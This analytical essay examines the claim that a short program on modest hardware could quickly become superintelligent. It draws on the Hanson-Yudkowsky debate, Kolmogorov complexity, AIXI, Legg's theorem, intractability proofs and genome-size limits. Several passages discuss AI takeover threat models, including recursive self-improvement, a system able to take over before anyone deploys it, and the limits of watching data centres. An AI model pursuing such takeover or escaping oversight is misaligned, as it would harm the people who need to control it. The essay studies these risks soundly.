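# Could simple code produce superintelligence? The claim and the case against it

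## What the claim says and what critics call baseless

Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built one, and the people who expect one disagree about what it would take. Some writers on AI risk think that a fairly short program on modest hardware could be enough, and that it could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. Critics say this idea has no basis.

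The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this claim in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the transcript ("foom" is slang for the sudden rise). Yudkowsky described a small team of programmers who have some deep new insights, combine them with other researchers' published work, and build an AI in a basement that is smart enough to reprogram itself. In Hanson's description, somebody writes the right sort of code and turns it on, and a box that hardly knows anything at the start outcompetes the entire rest of the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky called the scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a nickname he admitted to stealing.

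### Four claims in one

The basement scenario contains four claims that are worth pulling apart.

1. A short program is enough. A small set of principles, once somebody finds them, suffices to build a general intelligence, so the instructions that people have to write stay short. This is the simple-core hypothesis.
2. Modest hardware is enough. The program needs a computer or a small cluster of them, and no building full of chips.
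3. Ability rises sharply. The system goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, or within about two years at the outside.
4. The ability is general. One system is superhuman at nearly all intellectual work, whereas a chess program is superhuman at chess.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A short program does not necessarily run on modest hardware. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation is short, but no computer on Earth could finish running it from the opening position. A sharp rise in skill also does not guarantee general ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go from scratch and was far beyond human strength after three days, but it could play only Go.

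Hanson accepted that machы abilities could rise sharply without a short program. In the 2011 debate he described brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and model its cells on a computer. An emulation does nothing useful until the model is right, and then it works as well as the person did. If computing is cheap by then, its owner can run a great many copies at once, though Hanson thought such cheap computing relatively unlikely. Everything that matters in this sudden jump comes from copying a vast amount of detail from a person's brain.

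### What has to be simple

Source code is the set of instructions that people write. In older software, those instructions determine nearly everything the program does. A payroll program, for example, applies the right tax rates because a programmer typed them in. In machine learning, the source code contains a learning procedure, and most of what the finished system can do comes from running that procedure on data.

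Most AI systems today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random. The training program feeds in an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word missing, and the network outputs a guess. The program then calculates how wrong the guess was and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made it less wrong. After a great many rounds, the weights hold grammar, facts and a fair amount of skill that no programmer wrote down. Learned content here means everything a system acquires in this way, in training or later in use. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

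"Simple" could mean that the code is short, that the learned content is small, that the system needs little data, or that it runs on cheap hardware. A system can be simple in one of these ways and not in others. The source code of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is tiny next to the billions of weights that training produces, and the data and hardware required are enormous. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts about such a model even if one correctly says that simple code produced it and the other replies that nothing about it is simple, which is true of everything except the code.

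In Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario, the AI's code would be short, but once running it would very quickly absorb large amounts of information from the Internet. He also measured simplicity by counting ideas. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights, each the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality, to build a working artificial mind. He was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand, and he doubted that it was as high as a hundred. The estimate was his impression from reading the field, not a calculation, and it gives little indication of how many lines of code the ten insights would fill.

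He and Hanson disagreed about a related question, whether a mind's abilities depend more on its architecture (its basic design) or its content (the knowledge and skills it holds). Hanson thought they depended mostly on content.

### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between a program and what it learns predates the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage (about 125 megabytes) to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years to write that much by hand, even if they discarded nothing.

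Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism was slight enough to program easily. He left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference.

Turing therefore hoped that a short program would be enough, and he was fairly confident that modest hardware would be, since he saw no need for faster components than he had. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. But he did not propose a sharp rise in machine intelligence, and he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The closest he came to proposing such a rise was an analogy with an atomic pile.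 He suggested that an idea put to most human minds produces on average less than one idea in reply, while in a few minds it sets off a theory, as a neutron sets off a chain reaction in a large enough pile. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admitted that he was offering no convincing argument.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, turned something like that chain reaction into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage together with Good's forecast that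 such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The century ended without one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", so he was not predicting that someone could build it in a basement.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also held a mixed position. He thought the change could come in the blink of an eye, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two. But he also expected many false starts in developing the software, so the hardware would be substantially more powerful than a human brain by the time anyone succeeded. He said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030.

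Yudkowsky named the starting point of such an explosion a "seed AI". He dates the term to 1998 in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for MIRI, the research institute where he works. There he more or less accepts the definition given by his opponent, the AI researcher François Chollet. A seed AI, so defined, begins slightly above human ability and designs better AIs. This starts a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the methods that make AI systems, including itself, capable. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred to ask more broadly how a thinking system's power grows with more resources and more work on its design, with self-improvement as one input among several.

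Chollet's wording also leaves unclear where the rise begins. A seed AI that starts above human level has already come most of the way to superintelligence before the explosion starts, and the definition doesn't specify how long that took or what resources it required. Hanson's basement scenario is more demanding, because its box starts out barely able to do anything and must go the whole way quickly.

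Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued the matter at length in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve the tools again, and keep going in private until it can take over the world. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he spent years working on that, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson explained the failure by arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large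 community of builders and users.

The formal question at the 2011 Jane Street debate was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or the first industrialists had. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between this question, which is about one group's lead over others, and the question of whether any program could gain ability so fast. One objection is that no such program exists. The other is that such programs exist but many groups would reach them together, trading improvements as they went, and this objection is compatible with all four claims. While pressing the point, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine the right program arriving by magic and running on "a modern-day large computing cluster", so his argument did not require hardware that would fit in a basement.

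In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restated the claim for a period when large language models dominate AI. He believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has yet found and which language models lack. He accepts all four parts of the claim and goes further than most on hardware, guessing that about one gaming graphics card would be enough even for training. Unlike older versions of the claim, his does not rely on self-improvement. Once the new kind of system does anything impressive, he expects it to reach superintelligence after perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters.

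Byrnes says that simple code can still be hard to find. Many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover, and researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Pearl and others gave them a clean framework. He acknowledges that most of his colleagues consider the older basement scenario somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. He thinks this is because they expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He expects language models never to get there, and says in the essay that he will not argue for that belief. If he is right, the huge cost of today's models is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, but their successes can't be strong evidence for it either.

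### Three charges in one word

"Baseless" can mean that the claim is false, that nothing supports it, or that it is improbable. Each charge calls for a different answer.

Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, says the claim is false. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he predicts that there will be no "wonder algorithm" and no foom, "just better and better gadgets", because he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argued in reply that superintelligence is possible. An AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster, would do in a year what Einstein could have done with a millennium in peak condition. If it were joined by sped-up copies of other great minds, thousands of each, they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth.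 Anyone who grants that a computer could in principle simulate a brain would find it hard to call this impossible.

The argument from brain simulation is a good answer to a flat denial of superintelligence, but it does not support the simple-core hypothesis. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein would include everything he had learned, so it would not be a short program. Aaronson says only that the remaining question is one of engineering, and that a person could consistently believe that progress so far has brought us no closer to superintelligence.

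The technology writer Kevin Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog The Technium in 2017. He lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover and finds no evidence for any of them, though he allows that they "might be true in the future". A lack of evidence so far is compatible with the claim being true, and evidence could still turn up. But Kelly also calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. That argument is closer to Pinker's denial than to an objection about missing evidence.

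His list also fits the basement scenario rather loosely. The assumptions are that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will be general-purpose, that silicon can support human intelligence, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that superintelligence would solve most of our problems. The list includes generality but not the short program, and a system could be far more intelligent than the best humans without being nearly unlimited. So Kelly could be right about several of these assumptions and still leave much of the claim unrefuted.

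Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so the evidence for the claim has to be indirect. It comes from what theory permits, what brains do with the resources they have, and how existing systems have behaved. A critic who has examined that evidence and found it weak has a stronger objection than one who only notes that simple code has not produced superintelligence yet.

Hanson argued only that the claim was improbable, and granted at the start of the 2011 debate that Yudkowsky might be right. The full claim requires all four parts to be true, so it can be improbable even if no single part has been refuted. If someone gave the short program a 70 percent chance, and gave each further part 70 percent assuming the earlier ones held, the full claim would have a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. With 40 percent at each step, the chance would be under 3 percent. Hanson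 did not do this calculation and gave no figure, saying only that the chance was small. He also thought the possibility was worth protecting against and was glad that somebody was working on it.

That attitude makes sense given what the claims would mean for catastrophic risk. If ability rises sharply, there would be little warning. Byrnes expects that nobody will deploy the new kind of system, even inside the company that made it, before it is able to take over, so there would be no series of weaker versions to test and no smaller accidents to learn from. If modest hardware is enough, there would also be few large facilities to watch. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once the method is known, and thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where the giant data centres are and what runs in them. The two claims are separable, and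 so are the dangers that follow from them. A sharp rise that needed a giant data centre would still give little warning, but inspectors would know where to look.

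## What mathematics says about short programs and general intelligence

Mathematicians have studied the first of the four claims, that a short program is enough, under the convenient assumption that computing power is unlimited. The claim holds up very well under that assumption. Most of the dispute is about how much of it still holds when running time matters.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard measure of simplicity dates from 1965, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that generates it. A string of a million ones is simple in this sense, because the Python program print("1"*1000000) generates it in eighteen characters, or 144 bits. A record of a million coin flips is almost certainly complex. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so not every string can have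 a program shorter than itself. By the same counting, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The first million binary digits of π look as patternless as the coin flips, but their complexity is low because a short program computes them.

The measure depends on the choice of programming language, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen note in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025). But adding a translator of fixed length lets a program written for one language run in another. Switching languages therefore changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long strings but can outweigh the rest of the measurement for short ones.

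No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A short program that outputs a string proves that the string is simple, but proving that no shorter program exists requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American AI pioneer, turned the idea that simpler explanations are likelier into an exact method of prediction. Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. Solomonoff's method considers every possible program whose output begins with those ten bits. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin ℓ times. The total weight of a string x is then

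$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where *U* is a general-purpose computer, *p* is a program, and *x\** means any output that starts with *x*. To forecast the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 against the total for those that continue with 1.

Suppose "repeat 01 for ever" takes 20 bits and "print 01 five times, then ones for ever" takes 30. The first program gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, so after seeing 0101010101 the method strongly favours 0 as the next bit. If the next bit is 1 instead, the first program is ruled out and the second's share of the total weight increases.

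Solomonoff proved that this works for any data that a computable process generates, including a random process with computable probabilities. The squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, added up over endlessly many predictions, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the true process, give or take a constant. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is roughly 350. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero. The predictor gets all its facts about the world from the data.

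### AIXI

A predictor only watches. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extends the method to an agent that acts, which he calls AIXI. The agent works in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action, and the environment returns an input that includes a reward. AIXI chooses its action in cycle *k* by this rule:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k} \dots \max_{y_m} \sum_{x_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

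- $k$ is the current cycle, and $m$ is the last cycle that the agent takes into account.
- $y$ is an action and $x$ is the input that follows it. Each input contains an ordinary observation and a number $r$, the reward.
- $q$ is a program that stands for one possible environment. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that turn the actions $y_1$ to $y_m$ into exactly the inputs $x_1$ to $x_m$. The inputs before cycle $k$ have already happened, so a program that conflicts with them drops out.
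- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is Solomonoff's weight, which is larger for shorter programs.
- Each sum over $x$ adds up the inputs that might come next, and each "max" picks the best action. They alternate because the agent will see each input before it has to choose its next action.
- "arg max" means the action for which the whole total is largest.

AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

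Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, though he expects its universal optimality to hold and has not fully proved it. Solomonoff's guarantee does not extend to agents that act. If an agent's first action permanently closes one of two doors, and all the rewards are behind that door, the agent will get nothing however much it learns afterwards. Hutter does prove the weaker result that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some.

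He also points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car, because nobody has defined that problem exactly. He offers AIXI as a definition of the whole AI problem. The definition fits on one line, which is some evidence that general intelligence has a simple description. However, it can't serve as a design because AIXI is uncomputable. The last sum in the definition runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

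Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl, that a computer could in principle run. It runs only programs of at most *l* bits, each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. AIXItl excludes any program without a proof that its estimates are never too high, and takes the action with the highest remaining estimate. By Hutter's measure, it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same two limits.

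The trouble is that choosing each action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. With *l* set at 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs to try, and a machine that could test 10¹⁸ complete programs a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, too short even for the Python program that prints a million ones. Raising the limit to that program's 144 bits would increase the time to about fifty million times the age of the universe.

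AIXItl is simple if "simple" means short code, but it would take impossibly long to run. It shows that a short program can produce intelligence in principle, but not that one could do so on a computer in someone's basement.

### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable too, so no computer can run it. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that any program nearly as general must be complex.

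Legg considers programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. There is no limit on the time it takes for each guess or the data it sees. Legg proves that if a predictor *p* learns every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity *n* or less, then K(*p*) > *n* − *c*, where K(*p*) is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*.

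The short proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the bits before it. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, and one that succeeds on every sequence up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because the program can compute which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

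Legg concludes that very powerful predictors are necessarily complex, and this sounds like bad news for the simple-core hypothesis. How bad depends on the size of *n*. He also proves that the bound is nearly exact, since for every *n* there is a predictor that does the job with only slightly more than *n* bits. To cover every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, the shortest predictor would therefore need about a million bits itself. That is 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph from a phone. Mathematicians would not call such a program elegant, but as software it is small. (Legg's construction shows only that the program exists. It relies on a built-in number that nobody has a general way to compute.)

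The theorem is also a worst-case result, because the predictor has to learn every sequence up to the complexity limit, including the contrarian ones. Learning many complex sequences is much easier. For example, one short program can learn any sequence that repeats a block of random bits forever, even if the block is a billion bits long. Such a sequence can be far more complex than the program, but the program doesn't need to contain the block because it can find it in the data.

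The most important limit on the theorem is in Legg's own paper. He describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit appears within 2ⁿ steps of computation, for all *n* beyond some point. After reading *n* bits, it runs every program of *n* bits or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those whose output matches the data, and uses the first of these to predict the next bit. The predictor's length is constant, however complex the sequence. Sequences that do need a complex predictor must therefore be extremely slow to generate, taking about 10³⁰ steps by the hundredth bit, and Legg calls them practically impossible to compute. There is little reason to expect such sequences in the data an AI meets, which physical processes produce at an ordinary pace.

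This defence of short programs again relies on a very slow program. After a hundred bits of data, Legg's short predictor could need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. A predictor fast enough to be useful has a weakness that the slow one avoids, because its contrarian sequence is also fast to generate. An opponent with a copy of the program can run it, see its next guess, and do the opposite. This weakness is serious in a guessing game or in computer security, but not in weather forecasting, because the weather does not react to forecasts.

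Legg adds a result in the style of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system rich enough to state the question, once *n* passes some limit, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*, even if it does. He puts the limit at around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of system, and infers that beyond some point the search for very general prediction algorithms must be mainly experimental. This is slight evidence against the idea that a small team could deduce the right program from deep principles, but not against the program's existence. Engineers routinely use learning programs without proof that they succeed universally.

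### Can a program make something more complex than itself?

Another argument from Kolmogorov complexity is that recursive self-improvement is impossible. The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a version by the Twitter user @atroyn, who defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly. On this view, a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself. An AI that improves itself would have to output a program more complex than it is, which @atroyn argues no program can do.

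The last step is right, or very nearly. If one program outputs another without taking in any data, then "run the first program and take its output" fully describes the second, so the second program's complexity can exceed the first's only by the few bits needed for that instruction. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner of a final contest. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is essentially no greater than that of the program that produced it.

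The argument applies only to a program that takes in no data. In the basement scenario, the AI reads the Internet, which can add any amount of complexity. Byrnes's new kind of system would also learn from data. A program without outside data could not find out some things, such as how a coin landed in another room, and neither could any successor it designed, but the scenario does not require the AI to work without data.

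The argument also fails in the sealed case, because it assumes that a better predictor must be more complex. A reader of the post gave the example of two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. The second program is both shorter and more accurate. Bad predictors can be very complex, since a full description of one has to include all its peculiar mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would also make a program more complex, but nobody would expect that to make it cleverer.

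Chess illustrates the difference between description length and usefulness. A table listing the best move in every possible position would be too large to store anywhere, yet its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because a short program could generate it by trying every continuation. A practical chess engine with a large store of learned weights has higher Kolmogorov complexity than the table and plays worse, but people use it because it answers within seconds. Most people would consider a program that made the same moves a thousand times faster an improvement, but Kolmogorov complexity does not measure speed.

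As an extreme case, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and spreads until a vast civilisation of superhuman minds fills it. By the mathematical measure, the civilisation contains at most 400 bits of complexity. It is therefore much less complex than the human programmer who wrote the code, even though it is much more capable. Neither the civilisation nor a sealed self-improving mind could solve every case of the halting problem (telling which programs eventually stop), but this limit still leaves plenty of room for minds more capable than humans.

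A more careful reading of @atroyn's argument holds up against some of this. If the first program is already the shortest one that predicts the world as accurately as it does, a better predictor cannot be shorter, and a sealed program cannot produce one that is more than slightly longer. This is true but has little application, because nobody has given a reason to think the first self-improving AI, written by people in a hurry, would be the shortest possible program with its ability.

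### The proof that human-like AI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody could find a human-like program by learning from data within any reasonable time. This objection concerns finding the program, whereas the earlier ones concern how complex a general program has to be. The paper grants that a human-like program exists, because it accepts for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation. If the proof is correct, the simple-core hypothesis faces a serious problem even with a giant data centre, because most versions of it rely on a short program that learns.

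The proof features a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, free of errors and bias. She can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds to situations in ways a person might. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin that does not shrink too fast as the situations grow more complex. For example, if a human might give 10 of the 1,000 possible responses to a situation, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time.

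The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a method for solving one problem would also solve a second. If the second is known to be hard, the first must be hard too. Here the second problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples, each a string of bits paired with a single bit, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to say which. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has an efficient method and most computer scientists believe none exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's learning method would solve it, so her task is intractable too. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

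*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce the task as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their formal proof lets the examples come from any source that a reasonably fast program can sample. The proof therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the unlearnable sources.

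Guerzhoy replaces human-like AI in the proof with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, though neural networks have been doing it since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, so something must be wrong with the proof.

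Human behaviour is full of structure. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and someone writing English mostly produces grammatical sentences. A learning method with the right built-in leanings, or inductive biases, can exploit such structure while remaining hopeless on arbitrary data. Convolutional networks, for instance, suit natural images particularly well. (The no-free-lunch theorems, which concern performance averaged over all possible problems, leave room for this.)

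Van Rooij's defenders could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a secret code. For example, people can follow algorithms that scramble their input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy doubts this repair would work. Human working memory is small, so people carry out long calculations on paper, and if the data include the intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the key to a cipher, nobody can learn to predict the result, but that tells us little about intelligence.

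The central objection is that the published proof relies on a fact about human behaviour that it never supplies, and I find no good answer to this. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved the opposite either, so whether human behaviour is tractable to learn remains an open mathematical question. A proof about human-likeness also would not settle the question of superintelligence, because a system could do nearly all intellectual work better than people do while behaving nothing like a person.

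### Hard problems and superhuman ability

A broader form of the complexity objection concerns useful problems in general, not just human behaviour. Many of these problems are so hard that a large increase in computing power only slightly increases the size of problem one can solve. The writer Ramez Naam has argued on these grounds that an AI could not quickly become far more intelligent than people. He reasons that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build only a mind 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

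Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, answers Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, remarking that an AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. His main reply is that the objection depends on several premises: most tasks that matter are hard in the technical sense; hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, so the best solver is only slightly ahead of the rest; a slight lead brings only slightly greater rewards; and those rewards do not accumulate. Gwern thinks every one of these premises is doubtful or false.

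The first link fails because hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a textbook example of a hard problem. Yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. Delivery companies don't need routes any closer to the shortest than that. Go is at least as hard in theory, and computers play it far better than any person.

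Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors by design. Two solvers may face the same steep growth in difficulty as problems get larger while one runs a million times faster, and the theory does not determine whether the faster one is the human or the machine. Small leads can also matter a great deal. By the standard rating formula, a chess engine rated 3358 should score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. Gwern calculates that its chance of winning rises to about 99.8 percent over a five-game match.

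These replies seem to me to defeat the claim that hard problems put a ceiling on AI near the human level. People face the same hard problems, and nothing in the theory implies that human shortcuts are the best available. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in denying that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI or people can do. The theory is a fair guide to why sorting a list is easy and exactly simulating a large quantum system on an ordinary computer is not. That difference would apply to a superintelligence too.

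Gwern's case also supports the basement scenario less than it supports superintelligence in general. Two of his replies are that a powerful AI can acquire more hardware and that its owners can run many copies. These are sensible, but both require more than modest hardware. He acknowledges that setting real limits on AI would require a much more detailed analysis, connecting computing resources to performance and performance to results in the world.

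### Short and fast

Short, fast programs exist for limited kinds of pattern. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which is related to the methods used in common file-compression software, fits on a page and runs quickly. Legg mentions it as a general predictor that can learn some complex sequences but not others. It can learn repeated phrases in a text, but it cannot discover the laws of motion, however much repetition it sees. AIXItl could in principle find those laws, given a large enough limit on program length and more time than the universe has existed.

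The theorems therefore prove that short general programs exist in principle. It is still unknown whether a program can be short, fast and general on real-world problems, because nobody has proved such a program impossible or derived one from the mathematics.

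## What the human brain and genome show about how simple intelligence could be

The mathematics leaves open whether one program can be short, fast and general. The human brain is fast enough to catch a ball and general enough to have invented calculus, so the remaining question is whether the instructions for building one are short. Most of those instructions are in the genome, and geneticists have measured its length.

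### The genome as a limit

DNA is a string of four kinds of chemical letter, so each letter holds two bits of information. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky put the human genome at 750 megabytes and said at least 90 percent of it was junk, meaning DNA that does nothing useful. That left at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system, though he thought the brain used its complexity much more effectively.

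Later genetics has changed these figures only a little. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports a gapless sequence of 3,054,815,472 letters, or about 764 megabytes. The gene count has fallen from Yudkowsky's thirty thousand to about twenty thousand that code for proteins, and *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene set* argues that even this count is too high.

The size of the useful share is harder to establish. Mutations occur all over the genome, but natural selection removes the harmful ones, so DNA that has changed unusually little over millions of years probably does something. Early comparisons between species found that 5 or 6 percent of the genome was constrained in this way. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) raised the estimate to 8.2 percent. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023)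 reports a comparison of 240 mammal species that raised it to at least 11.6 percent, which is 332 million letters, or 83 megabytes. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* infers that mutations do harm at 9.0 to 9.2 percent of the DNA that does not code for proteins. Adding the roughly 2 percent of the genome that does code for them again gives about 83 megabytes.

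These estimates could be too low or too high. Rands and colleagues point out that comparisons across mammals mostly miss DNA that became useful only recently, and some of that DNA may be what sets human brains apart. On the other hand, a letter that can change in some ways without harm carries less than two bits.

Some biologists think the useful share is far larger. Cai (2026), in *“Dark” or “Junk”?*, explains that cells copy more than 75 percent of the genome into RNA. The dispute is over how much of this copying is noise. *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* compares the real genome with reversed and shuffled versions and finds more copying than chance would produce. That is some evidence of undiscovered function, but it doesn't come close to showing that every copied letter matters. If every one did, the limit would rise to about 570 megabytes.

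An adult brain has about 100 billion neurons (nerve cells) and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between them). If any neuron could connect to any other, recording where one synapse leads would take about 37 bits, and recording them all would take about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the size of the whole genome. The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram, and most of the detail must come from chance and experience. Neuroscientists call the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

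*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, describes how evolution could build a large brain from a limited genome. The genome can specify every connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer. For a larger brain, it can specify a small pattern that the tissue repeats as it grows. The main visual area of the human cortex has some 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think its starting design is more complex than that of a much smaller area.

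Eighty-three megabytes is very little for a brain but rather a lot for a program. At forty characters a line, it would come to about two million lines of code, which would take Turing's sixty programmers more than thirty years to write. The simple-core hypothesis requires the relevant part to be much smaller, and it probably is, since the same DNA also has to build a liver and an immune system. Cannell argues that most of the brain's own share must go on the low-level machinery of neurons, synapses and chemical signals, which an AI can replace with ordinary chips. But nobody knows how much remains after these deductions. Many genes serve several organs at once, so we can't simply subtract the liver's share.

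### What the cell contributes

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and the genome raises a similar problem because it runs on a living cell. A fertilised egg already contains machinery that reads DNA and assembles proteins. Physics folds those proteins, and chemical signals spreading through the embryo steer what each new cell becomes. The DNA does not have to specify any of this, but an engineer who wanted to grow a brain in simulation would have to write all of it, and nobody knows how long that program would be.

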